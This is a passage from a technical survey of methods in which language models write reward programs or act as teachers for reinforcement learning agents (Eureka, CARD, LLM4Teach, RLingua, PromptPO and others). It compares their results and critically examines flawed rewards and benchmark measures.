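The tests covered nine tasks on the four-legged robot and eight on an arm with a dexterous hand. The system solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model combined ready-made skills. The template was important for the harder tasks. Without it, GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer often left out moving the hand to the handle. In ten attempts at each task on a real arm, the system picked up an apple seven times, picked up a cube seven times, and opened a drawer eight times.

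The restrictions that make this method reliable also limit it. Someone has to write a new template for each type of robot body, and the rewards cannot change over time. The user also has to be able to describe the goal, and Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example that is hard to put into words.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma and colleagues removed the template and let GPT-4 write whole reward programs. They expected many of these to be poor, so Eureka tests each one by training a policy on it. A search has six steps:

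1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward. A script selects the parts of the code that define the state and action variables.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each program returns its total reward and the value of every component, such as the distance to an object.
3. PPO trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
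4. A fitness function, *F*, scores the trained policies. This is the task's own measure of performance, such as whether the robot succeeded.
5. Another program summarises the training of the best policy in text. This summary, called reward reflection, lists the values of each reward component and of *F* at several points during training.
6. GPT-4 receives the best program with its summary and writes 16 new programs.

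After five rounds, the search returns the program with the highest fitness. In symbols, it looks for

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_R F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

where 𝒜(*R*) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces with reward *R*. The fitness function can be sparse, because Eureka only needs it to compare finished policies, while the policies themselves learn from the denser reward *R*.

Writing several programs at once also protects against crashes. Even if half of GPT-4's programs failed to run, the chance that all 16 failed would be 1 in 65,536. However, *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that each search can take up to 80 training runs, whereas its own method, which writes the controller itself as code, needs only one trial after each model call.

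One of the published programs rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first version added the raw distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more for staying away. The revised reward corrected this:

$$r = 0.5\,e^{-30 d_{\text{rot}}} + 0.3\,e^{-10 d_{\text{tip}}} - 0.2\,\mathbb{1}[\omega > 0.5]\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$$

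Here *d*rot is the error in orientation, *d*tip is the distance to the nearest fingertip, and ω is how fast the object spins. The last term is a new penalty for spinning faster than 0.5, but it is largest just above that limit and shrinks as the speed increases. The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and only about 0.001 at 1.5, so an object that spins very fast receives almost none. Anyone who reads the formula can find this flaw, which would be much harder to find in the weights of a reward model.

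### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym, and the other 20 required a pair of five-fingered hands, for example to pass an object from one hand to the other. The human baseline was the reward supplied with each task, usually a detailed program written by the researchers who designed the task. For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues used PPO to train five policies on each reward, with settings tuned for the human rewards.

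They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. For the Isaac Gym tasks, they normalised the scores as

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

where "Sparse" is the performance of a policy trained directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 matches the human reward when that reward improves on the sparse one. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the other 20, which makes 24 out of 29.

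The comparison also favours Eureka because it can try dozens of programs and select among them with the same fitness function that serves as the final test. The people who wrote the human rewards may have tuned them too, but nobody knows how many versions they tried.

When the summary given to GPT-4 contained only the fitness values, Eureka's average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 programs in one round also gave worse results than writing 16 in each of two rounds, so GPT-4 did use the feedback. With the older GPT-3.5, Eureka did worse but still matched or exceeded the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

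Eureka's rewards mostly correlated only weakly with the human ones, and in a few cases a negatively correlated reward did much better than the human one. Starting the search from a human reward gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

The best-known demonstration is a simulated hand that spins a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the sequence of orientations needed for spinning. It completed many cycles in a row, while policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete any. The result therefore depended on the order of training as well as the reward code.

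In a last experiment on qualities the fitness function leaves out, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments that replaced the automatic summary. The resulting policy ran a little more slowly but more steadily than the policy from the original search, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

### Text2Reward and CARD

Text2Reward, another method from 2023, writes a reward program from a description of the task and a compact outline of the environment's objects and variables. It does not need a search, and a person can watch the trained policy and suggest changes to the program. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reports that Text2Reward's programs matched or exceeded expert rewards on most of the manipulation tasks tested. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports success rates above 94% for the method on new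 locomotion tasks.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a method that avoids both the human comments and most of Eureka's training runs. CARD writes one reward program at a time. After the first training run, it records successful and failed episodes and uses them to check each revised program. A good program should give successful episodes a higher average reward per step than failed ones. If the share of correctly ordered episodes is too low, CARD skips the training run and asks the language model for another revision.

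This check would catch reward flooding in the room with two keys. Suppose the program adds 0.2 for every step with the blue key. An agent that picks up the key at step 20 and opens the door at step 40 earns 5 in total, or 0.125 per step. An agent that holds the key from step 20 until time runs out at step 100 earns 16, or 0.16 per step. The failed episode ranks higher, so CARD would reject the program without training an agent on it.

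Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot tasks, six of them from Meta-World. On ten tasks, policies trained on CARD's rewards did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert rewards, and on three of those they did clearly better. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. CARD still needs a signal showing which episodes succeeded.

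More revisions did not always help. On a door-unlocking task, the first revision had no effect, but the second added a large bonus for completion and improved the success rate considerably. A third revision made the policies worse on two other tasks.

Sun and colleagues also measured how often the generated code failed to run. The rate was 48% for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka, 12% for CARD and 6% for Language to Rewards, where the language model mostly sets numbers. Text2Reward's failures often came from using variables that did not exist. These rates don't include code that runs but rewards the wrong thing. The figures are from GPT-4 in 2024, and crashes are probably less common with current models.

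### A search without source code or a given measure

Eureka needs the environment's source code and a fitness function, and both can be hard to get for a real machine. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presented LEARN-Opt, which starts from a written description of the system and the goal. The description explains the observations and actions, for example by stating that the first number in the observation is the position of a pole.

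LEARN-Opt has a language model write eight reward programs, then trains a policy on each and records its behaviour. To compare the policies, it builds three analysers. For each analyser, a language model proposes a measure of success, then writes one program to calculate it and another to rank the policies by it. The analysers vote on the best reward program, which the language model revises in the next round. Later rounds reuse the same analysers.

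Cardenoso and Caarls also ran Eureka, providing a useful independent test of it. They used the small model GPT-4.1-nano to run ten searches with each method on five tasks, then trained policies on each final reward with four new random seeds. The table compares the results with those from the rewards supplied with the simulator.

| Task and measure | Supplied reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
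|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared error of the angle, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hover: distance from the target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Run on four legs: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Run on two legs: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Open a drawer: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

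The average search did worse than the supplied reward on every task with both methods. The best of ten searches beat the supplied reward on four tasks with each method, but this overstates what a user could expect, because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best reward using the same scores in the table. A user of LEARN-Opt would need a measure of success to make that choice, and the method is supposed to make such a measure unnecessary.

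These results show that a single search with a small model is unreliable. They do not refute the original Eureka experiments, which used GPT-4, twice as many programs per round and a different learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues also repeated each search five times to find better rewards.

LEARN-Opt also depends on source code more than its design suggests. Cardenoso and Caarls based their descriptions partly on the environments' source code, so a person had already picked out the relevant information. They believe Eureka failed on the drawer task because the source code it received did not match the goal well. Giving LEARN-Opt a predefined measure raised the average speed in the four-legged task from 5.30 to 7.01, almost the speed achieved with the supplied reward, but it had little effect on the drawer task and worsened the pole-balancing results.

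### What the 2026 comparisons found

Newer methods often combine reward code with judgements from a model. In *RDA* (2026), a VLM examines images of the trained policy's behaviour, diagnoses what went wrong and checks which parts of the task the policy completed. This replaces Eureka's numerical summaries. The reward during training still comes from code, so the VLM has to judge only a small number of finished policies.

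*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods, including Eureka and RDA, with the same number of training runs for each. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward programs instead of only the best one, was the strongest overall, although RDA did better on a set of humanoid tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

The same work tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

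- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking reward programs by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Most of the more complicated ideas made no clear difference, but sampling several programs is still important. In one round, Eureka generated eight reward programs for a Meta-World task in which a robot presses a button. All eight ran, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

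Later rounds brought smaller gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is because most programs are weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjust the weights. This fits with Eureka's results, where a second round helped, but it suggests that many more rounds are not worthwhile.

A VLM can also replace the fitness function, at least on some tasks. ERA-U, a modified version of RDA, ranks reward programs by a VLM's rating of how fully the policy completed the task, and never uses the benchmark's score during a search. It ranked above all the earlier methods that use this score, except REvolve. Unlike RDA, it also shows the VLM the simulator's variables along with the images, which addresses the problem of details that a camera cannot capture.

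The benchmark's own rewards can be wrong too. Two of the researchers judged from videos whether the trained policies had completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine reached at least 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also reached a similar score for walking and crawling with simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place.

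In one assistance task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's arm at one point pressed on it with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The task was simulated and the study had only two raters, but few people would dispute these examples. When a search ranks programs by a flawed measure, improving the search can make the policy better at exploiting the flaw.

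### Four kinds of reward in one experiment

Reward code and model judgements are hard to compare because they are usually tested in different experiments. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues tested four kinds of reward in the same four domains: web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and three Meta-World tasks. The policies received no environment reward, only a direct score, a similarity between embeddings, the output of a reward model trained on AI feedback, or the output of reward code. Each result averages ten runs.

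AI feedback was the only method that worked in all four domains, and embeddings gave the worst results overall. The success of reward code depended heavily on whether the program had suitable variables to read. Klissarov and colleagues examined this further in Meta-World by varying the information available to the language model. Each figure is followed by its standard error.

| Reward | Input | Model | Additional help | Success rate |
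|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Images | GPT-4o | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code | Images | GPT-4o | An expert demonstration | 79% ± 7 |
| Code | State of the robot's body and the object | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code | State of the robot's body and the object | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Functional knowledge of the environment | 10% ± 3 |
| Code | State of the robot's body and the object | GPT-4o | None | 5% ± 3 |
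| Code | State of the robot's body and the object | GPT-4o | Functional knowledge of the environment | 76% ± 6 |
| AI feedback | Images | PaliGemma | None listed | 72% ± 8 |

The three highest results are too close to rank, but the methods behind them had different requirements. GPT-4o wrote useful code only when given a demonstration or background knowledge about the environment. Llama 3 rarely produced a useful reward even with this background knowledge. PaliGemma has only about 3 billion parameters, but it had the easier task of comparing images.

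The 72% average for PaliGemma, however, probably comes from the version given extra training on about 100 captions written by GPT-4o, unless it covers fewer than three tasks. Without that training, AI feedback reached only 15% success on one of the three tasks, sweeping an object into a hole, so an average of 72% would require 100% on the other two.

The experiment also did not test reward code at its best. The two code methods were adaptations of earlier ones, including Language to Rewards, and neither included Eureka's search. A single program can easily fail even when a batch of eight would contain a good one. The prompts for the other three domains were also vague, asking for code that "will help make progress towards the goal" without explicitly asking for a reward function.

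CARD, a better code method, was tested on two of the same Meta-World tasks, opening a drawer and sweeping, and did much better than the other code methods on sweeping. But CARD also had a detailed outline of the environment and a success signal, which the AI feedback did not use. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same information and the same number of training runs, for example by using the success signal to choose between several prompts for AI feedback.

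GPT-4o and Llama 3 are also far behind the best models of 2026 at programming, so their low success rates without help are not a good guide to current limits. The need for information about the environment is more likely to persist. Haiku 4.5, a much newer model, still misread the MiniGrid interface in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and even a better model cannot work out what an unlabelled variable means if the prompt doesn't explain it.

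The results therefore favour AI feedback when the only input is a camera image or a text message, but they do not show that it beats reward code in a simulator with well-documented variables, where code is exact and needs almost no compute. The choice also depends on the goal. "Open the drawer by 35 centimetres" is easy to write as a program, while "walk gracefully" needs a measurable substitute, such as a penalty for sudden movements, that may miss much of what people mean by "gracefully".

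| | Reward code | Model judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Variables that record the relevant facts, with source code or a description that explains them. A search also needs a way to rank the trained policies. | Text or images that show the relevant facts, and a description of the goal |
| Language model calls during training | None while a policy trains. A search calls the model between training runs. | One for each new item with direct scores. None with AI feedback if the reward model is ready before training. |
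| Inspectability | People can read every term and find errors before training, but may not foresee how a policy will exploit them. | People can check individual answers and explanations, but cannot read a reward model's rule from its weights. |
| Goals that are hard to write down | Need a measurable substitute, which people can improve by commenting on the trained policy. | A model can judge them from a description or examples, but its judgement may be wrong or inconsistent. |

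## Target actions from a language model

Action supervision gives the student target actions to imitate, so it has less to discover by trial and error than with a reward alone.

LLM4Teach, which Zhou and colleagues used in the room with two keys, works this way. They published the first version in 2023 and the final one in 2024, so the language models it uses as teachers are much weaker than current ones, but later methods share most of its design.

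### From a choice of options to a probability for each move

For each state *s* that the student visits, LLM4Teach computes a target in four steps:

1. The MiniGrid parser turns the state into a caption *c*(*s*).
2. The language model summarises the scene, reasons about what to do, and chooses an option. The options are to explore, go to an object, pick it up, drop it, or open it.
3. The program repeats the same prompt several times and counts the answers. If "go to the blue key" comes up in 7 of 10 answers, its probability is 0.7. With an open model, the program can read the probabilities of the relevant tokens instead.
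4. Each option is a small policy that gives the next move. The program weights these moves by the probabilities of their options.

The result is the teacher's distribution over moves:

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \sum_k \Pr_{\text{LLM}}\big(k \mid c(s)\big)\,\pi_k(a \mid s)$$

Here *k* runs over the options, and π*ₖ* is the policy of option *k*. Suppose the blue key is to the agent's left and the red key is straight ahead, so the route to the blue key starts with a left turn and the route to the red key starts with a step forward. If the language model chooses the blue key 70% of the time and the red key 30%, the teacher's distribution is 0.7 for turning left and 0.3 for stepping forward. If both keys were on the left, turning left would have a probability of 1, and the teacher's uncertainty about the colours would have no effect until the two routes separated.

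### A distillation loss that fades out

The student minimises the sum of an ordinary reinforcement learning loss and a weighted distillation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[H\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over states that the student visits, and *H* measures the difference between the two distributions. One choice for *H* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

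$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_T(a)\ln\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

If the teacher gives 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to stepping forward, while the student gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.236 - 0.153 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. In Habitat, where the actions are continuous, Zhou and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

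The weight λ sets how strongly the teacher influences the student. In MiniGrid, it started at 10, fell steadily to 0.1 over 1,000 training iterations, stayed there for another 1,000, and then dropped to zero. The disagreement in the example would add about 0.8 to the loss at the start and 0.008 during the second stage. Once λ is zero, only the environment reward drives the updates, so the student can unlearn the teacher's mistakes.

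The shape of this schedule mattered a lot. On the coloured-key task, a constant weight of 0.1 and two schedules that fell from 10 straight to zero all failed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the student's behaviour becomes unstable when the teacher's guidance stops, and that a period of weak guidance smooths the transition. They tested the schedules on only one task and chose the values by hand.

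### What the students achieved

The table shows success rates after training. "Options only" is hierarchical reinforcement learning with the same ready-made options but no language model. The MiniGrid figures are averages over 1,000 test runs, and the Habitat figures are averages over 100.

| Task | Teacher alone | Student | Options only | PPO from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, one key | 100.0% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 10.1% |
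| MiniGrid, lava | 54.6% | 90.9% | 85.1% | 5.0% |
| MiniGrid, coloured keys | 46.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 6.6% |
| MiniGrid, two exit doors | 37.2% | 93.1% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Habitat, navigate and pick | 62% | 69% | 12% | 0% |

The student did much better than its teacher on the coloured-key task. The main text of the paper reports an average return of 0.77 for the student and 0.52 for the teacher. The detailed results, which come from a larger set of test runs, give 0.78 for the student and 0.40 for the teacher.

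The teacher sometimes instructed the agent to pick up the red key to open the blue door. In other tasks, it instructed the agent to move into lava, keep exploring after finding the right key and door, or pick up a second key while already holding one. In Habitat, the student's lead is only seven successes in 100, which could be due to chance.

Much of the student's success in MiniGrid came from the options. Zhou and colleagues scripted them for the one-key task, and the "go to" option uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, so the student learned from a path planner as well as from a language model. Hierarchical reinforcement learning with the same options reached about the same success rates, and did slightly better on two tasks. The main benefit of the language model in these rooms was therefore faster learning. Its guidance ended after 2,000 iterations, whereas hierarchical reinforcement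 learning needed more than 10,000.

The language model contributed more in Habitat, where hierarchical reinforcement learning reached only 12%. The two Habitat options, navigating and picking up an object, were networks that Zhou and colleagues had trained beforehand in ten versions of the environment. PPO from scratch had no access to these skills, so a comparison with its 0% overstates the language model's contribution.

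### Soft and hard targets

A teacher that gives a single answer produces a hard target, with a probability of 1 for one move and 0 for the rest. Hard targets make the teacher's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the student gives 0.9 to turning left, which is correct, and 0.1 to stepping forward, but the teacher's top choice is stepping forward. A hard target produces a divergence of 2.30 nats. A soft target of 0.7 for stepping forward and 0.3 for turning left produces only 1.03 nats, so it pushes the student less strongly toward the wrong move.

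Zhou and colleagues compared soft and hard targets on the task where the agent may leave through either of two doors. Students learned faster from soft targets, and taking the probabilities from repeated queries or from token probabilities made no significant difference. Repeated queries require more calls to the model, but they also work with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The task suits soft targets particularly well because it often has two good answers.

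### A teacher that works from images

LLM4Teach requires people to build a captioner and a set of options. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Luu and colleagues, 2025) presents LVLM2P, a method that needs neither. LVLM2P sends an image of the grid to the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. It first prompts the model for the positions of the agent and its target and the direction the agent faces, then for a probability for each basic move. In one example, the agent faces up and its target, a purple door, is below it and to the left. The model gives 0.8 to turning left, 0.05 to turning right and 0.15 to going forward, and these probabilities become the target distribution in the KL term.

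Lee and colleagues tested LVLM2P on four MiniGrid tasks with sparse rewards. On average, it increased sample efficiency by a factor of 2.56 for PPO and 2.86 for A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm. In LavaGap, PPO needed about 5,300 environment steps to reach an average return of 0.91 with the teacher, compared with about 11,100 without it. Soft targets again performed better than hard ones.

Training with fewer environment steps may not cost less, because the language model calls add to the total. Prompting the model twice for each of 5,300 observations takes 10,600 calls, or fewer if a cache can supply some of the answers.

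The test conditions were also favourable, since the teacher saw the whole grid and succeeded about 96% of the time on its own. Each result comes from only three runs. The experiment is good evidence that a student can quickly copy a competent teacher, but it gives little evidence that a student can overtake a poor one. The best weight for the distillation loss in LavaGap was 0.01, a thousandth of LLM4Teach's starting value, and success declined when the weight rose above 1. A weight that works in one setup may therefore work poorly in another.

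### Why the student should choose the states

Researchers can collect a teacher's actions by having the teacher play while the student learns to copy it, or by having the student play while the teacher outputs the action it would take in each state. LLM4Teach and LVLM2P take the second approach.

The first approach leaves gaps in the training data. If the teacher always walks straight to the blue key, its episodes never include a state in which the agent holds the red key. A student that picks up the red key by mistake then has no example of how to recover, and its next action may take it even further from the states in that data.

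*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on 1,000 random grid worlds, with ordinary reinforcement learning policies as teachers rather than language models. During distillation, the teacher, the student or a uniformly random policy chose the actions. When the student chose them, it learned to match the teacher well in the states it reached on its own, which are the ones that matter after training. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that letting the student act is especially useful when the teacher is nearly deterministic, because such a teacher visits only a small share of the states.

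They also found that this kind of distillation may never converge when combined with rewards. Updating the student changes which states it will visit, but the usual distillation update ignores this effect, so the update is generally not the gradient of any loss function. In simple cases without rewards, where the student stores separate probabilities for each state, the student still converges to the teacher's policy.

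In their counterexample, the teacher can distinguish two states that look the same to the student. The student has to act the same way in both, and its policy oscillates because the teacher and the reward push it in different directions. This could also happen when the teacher is a language model, since teacher and student often receive different information. Stopping training early or reducing the learning rate can hide the problem. LLM4Teach avoids it in the last stage of training, when the distillation weight is zero.

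For methods that keep the teacher throughout training, Czarnecki and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting the disagreement between teacher and student in the next state. The student then also learns to avoid states where it cannot match the teacher. With this correction, the combined update is a true gradient, and the policy in the counterexample converges.

### Teachers written as programs

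Letting the student determine the states takes a lot of compute if each one requires a call to a language model. The language model can instead write a program that serves as the teacher and gives an action for any state with almost no compute.

*RLingua* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write controllers for a simulated robot arm. GPT-4 divided the task into phases, such as moving above a cube and closing the gripper, then wrote Python rules for each phase. For simpler tasks, a person could watch the controller and describe any problems in plain language. For harder ones, the prompt included a code template. The controllers issued movements of at most 5 centimetres along each axis, so they did not need ready-made options.

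At each training step, either the controller or the student chooses the action. The controller's probability of being chosen shrinks over time. Its steps go into one replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws samples, and the student's steps go into another. The student learns from the two buffers in different ways:

$$\ell(\theta) = \ell_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{IM}}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(s_n) - a_n\big)^2$$

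The first term uses the student's buffer and improves the policy with the environment reward. The second uses *N* samples from the controller's buffer and penalises the squared difference between the student's action and the controller's action *aₙ*. The squared difference replaces the KL divergence because this student outputs a single continuous action instead of a distribution. Since the controller and the student take turns within an episode, the controller also acts in states that the student has reached, which helps to cover states that pure imitation would miss.

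Chen and colleagues compared RLingua with TD3, the standard continuous-control algorithm it builds on. RLingua reached 80% success in less than a quarter of the steps TD3 needed on a reaching task, and in less than half on a pushing task. It also exceeded 80% success on all 12 tasks taken from RLBench, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, while TD3 failed completely on ten of them. The choice of tasks probably helped RLingua, because Chen and colleagues considered GPT-4's abilities when selecting them.

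RLingua's student policy almost never succeeded at stacking cubes, although GPT-4's controller succeeded 44% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the task, which makes rewards rarer and imitation harder. The controller's buffer may also have contributed, because it stores actions from failed episodes as well as successful ones.

*CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy written by a language model to restrict the student's actions instead of giving it a target to imitate. The policies control simulated walking robots by setting the torque, or turning force, at each joint. Gemini 2.0 wrote its policies in fewer than 100 lines of code. If such a policy proposes a torque of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the student can choose any value from 0.2 to 0.8. These limits apply at every step at first, then less and less often, and end after the first fifth of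 training.

The benefit depended on the quality of the written policy. On the four-legged Ant, CAMEL did nearly as well as with limits from a fully trained expert policy. On the one-legged Hopper, it did better than ordinary TD3 but worse than with expert limits. On Walker2d, where the written policy only stood still or tipped over, it did about as well as TD3. Even random limits did little harm to final performance, which suggests that temporary limits are a fairly safe way to use an unreliable teacher.

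Zhao and colleagues generated five policies for each robot, but human experts still had to choose the teacher by watching videos of them. For the Hopper, they chose a policy with a return of 408, although another candidate scored 1,007. A Hopper can earn about 1,000 by standing still, so selecting the policy with the highest return could have produced a worse teacher.

### When a written policy is enough

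If a language model can write a good controller, training a network may be unnecessary. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) examined this possibility in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, using a method called PromptPO. Gemini 3 Pro receives Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward function, but no explanation of how actions change the state. It writes ten policies, and PromptPO runs each one in the environment. The model then receives the results of the best policy, writes a short assessment and produces new policies for the next round.

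The comparison covered 19 environments. The baseline in each was the strongest of several reinforcement learning algorithms. The written policies matched or exceeded the baseline's average return in 15. They needed fewer environment steps in 14, and less than a tenth as many in 11.

The written policies needed fewer steps on all four Meta-World robot tasks, where an action moves the robot's hand by a small distance, but did worse than reinforcement learning on four of the six MuJoCo robot tasks, where most actions are joint torques. Gemini wrote proportional controllers for both groups. These apply a correction in proportion to the error, for example by moving the hand faster when it is further from the drawer handle. This works well for reaching a handle but poorly for coordinating several legs.

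Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill also created random grid worlds whose cells had hidden effects, such as sending the agent back to the start. Gemini's programs estimated these effects from experience and planned a route at every step. The programs matched the best reinforcement learning algorithm, but neither approach came close to the optimum in two of the five worlds, where the agent had to visit two special cells in the right order before the goal gave a reward. When the prompt included this rule, Gemini wrote a policy that followed it.

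These results strengthen the case for written policies that Zheng and colleagues made with 27 control tasks, but do not extend it to raw camera images. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill expect PromptPO to struggle if the reward comes from a neural network, because the language model could not read the reward's rules. This would include the reward models trained on AI feedback.

A written policy that is not good enough to use alone can still help train another policy. PromptPO's controllers did worse than reinforcement learning on the Hopper and Ant robots. CAMEL's policies were much weaker, but they sped up training on the same two robots.

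### Learning from successful episodes

Another way to handle an unreliable teacher is to discard its failures. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) had a larger language model play each task and kept only the successful episodes. It trained small language agents of 5, 10 or 50 million parameters, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's responses. The agents then played on their own and learned from the environment reward with PPO.

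These students differ from most small policies because they produce text as well as actions. In Crafter, they write a short explanation before each move. In WebShop, they search for products that match a customer's request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, they receive incomplete household instructions and can ask questions, such as where an object should go.

Students with more parameters did not reliably perform better. With the largest sets of demonstrations, all three sizes averaged between 8.6 and 8.7 of Crafter's 22 achievements after imitation. In WebShop, success rose from 49.6% with 5 million parameters to 56.8% with 10 million and 58.0% with 50 million. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the middle-sized student did best, at 67.2%, while the largest reached only 41.0%.

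The second stage allowed some students to outperform their teachers. In Crafter, an agent with 5 million parameters averaged 14.3 achievements by the end of PPO training, compared with 12 for its 27-billion-parameter teacher. In Alfworld-Dialogue, students trained with PPO solved 74.4% of the test tasks, compared with 67.9% for the teacher. In WebShop, no student reached the teacher's 70%. The Crafter and WebShop figures come from training episodes, so the Alfworld-Dialogue result is better evidence of performance on new tasks.

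Sorokin and colleagues also tested whether to keep the teacher involved in the second stage. In one version, the agents still trained occasionally on the teacher's responses, and a penalty kept their language close to what they had learned by imitation.

| Task | Environment reward only | With continued language supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| WebShop, success | 50.0% | 67.2% |
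| Alfworld-Dialogue, success on validation tasks | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The supervision helped in the first two tasks and hurt in the third. This may be because an Alfworld-Dialogue response is only a command or a question, so keeping the language close to the teacher's also restricts the agent's actions. In Crafter, the explanation is separate from the move, and supervision kept the explanations tidier. Agents trained on the reward alone often repeated phrases.

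A larger experiment trained an agent with 12.6 million parameters to play Crafter from the screen image. The agent first imitated about 4.4 million examples of a larger model's play, after which it averaged 8.96 achievements. It averaged 18.48 after 50 million decisions with rewards and continued supervision, and 19.19 after a billion, so most of its ability came from practice.

### Why a good judge can be a poor actor

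A language model may be able to judge the room with two keys without being able to act in it. Judging requires the model to rank holding the blue key above holding the red one, while acting requires it to work out whether to turn left or right and predict what will happen afterwards.

Klissarov and colleagues compared language models as actors and as judges in 2024. GPT-4o chose every action, with help from worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a prompt to criticise its own answers. The smaller open models Llama 3 and PaliGemma acted as judges, providing feedback used to train policies. GPT-4o matched these policies only in the web tasks and did much worse in Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World.

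The policies trained on AI feedback practised in the environment, while GPT-4o received no training there, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between judging and acting. It does show that a model can be useful as a judge in a task where a stronger model fails as an actor.

Klissarov and colleagues used two simple tests to look for an explanation. In the first, the language model saw an observation and an action, and chose which of two observations came next. In the second, it saw two successive observations and chose which of two actions connected them. One option was correct and the other random, so guessing would be right half the time. The model did relatively poorly on both tests, which suggests that it did not understand the actions or their effects very well. This does not fully explain the model's failure in Wordle, for which they suspect other causes.

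PaliGemma kept most of its general abilities after the caption training that improved its feedback. When Klissarov and colleagues instead trained it to choose a robot's actions, it improved at this but lost most of its earlier knowledge. This may not matter for a model used for only one task.

Newer models are better actors. Sorokin and colleagues cite published Crafter scores of 8.21 achievements for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.00 for Claude Opus 5 and 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Gemini received images and the other two models received text. These scores also do not show whether the same models would be even better as judges.

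PromptPO succeeded in Meta-World, where GPT-4o had failed as an actor, which suggests that the form of the model's output also matters. In PromptPO, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a controller and revised it based on its performance, instead of choosing each movement separately. Even so, it could not match reinforcement learning on most tasks that required joint torques.

Zhou and colleagues expect a highly qualified teacher to train a student faster by demonstrating actions than by judging the student's actions. They think judgements are more useful when the reward is hard to design. They also suggest using one language model in both roles. In the room with two keys, the model could start by proposing which key to fetch, then judge the student's attempts once the student had learned to move around.

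## Sample efficiency and what it costs

The usual argument for using a language model in training is sample efficiency, meaning that the policy needs fewer environment steps to reach a given success rate. The size of the reduction depends on the target. In LavaGap, LVLM2P's teacher roughly halved the steps PPO needed to reach a fixed return. On the coloured-key task, PPO from scratch rarely succeeded, so nobody knows how many steps it would need to reach 90% success, or whether it ever would.

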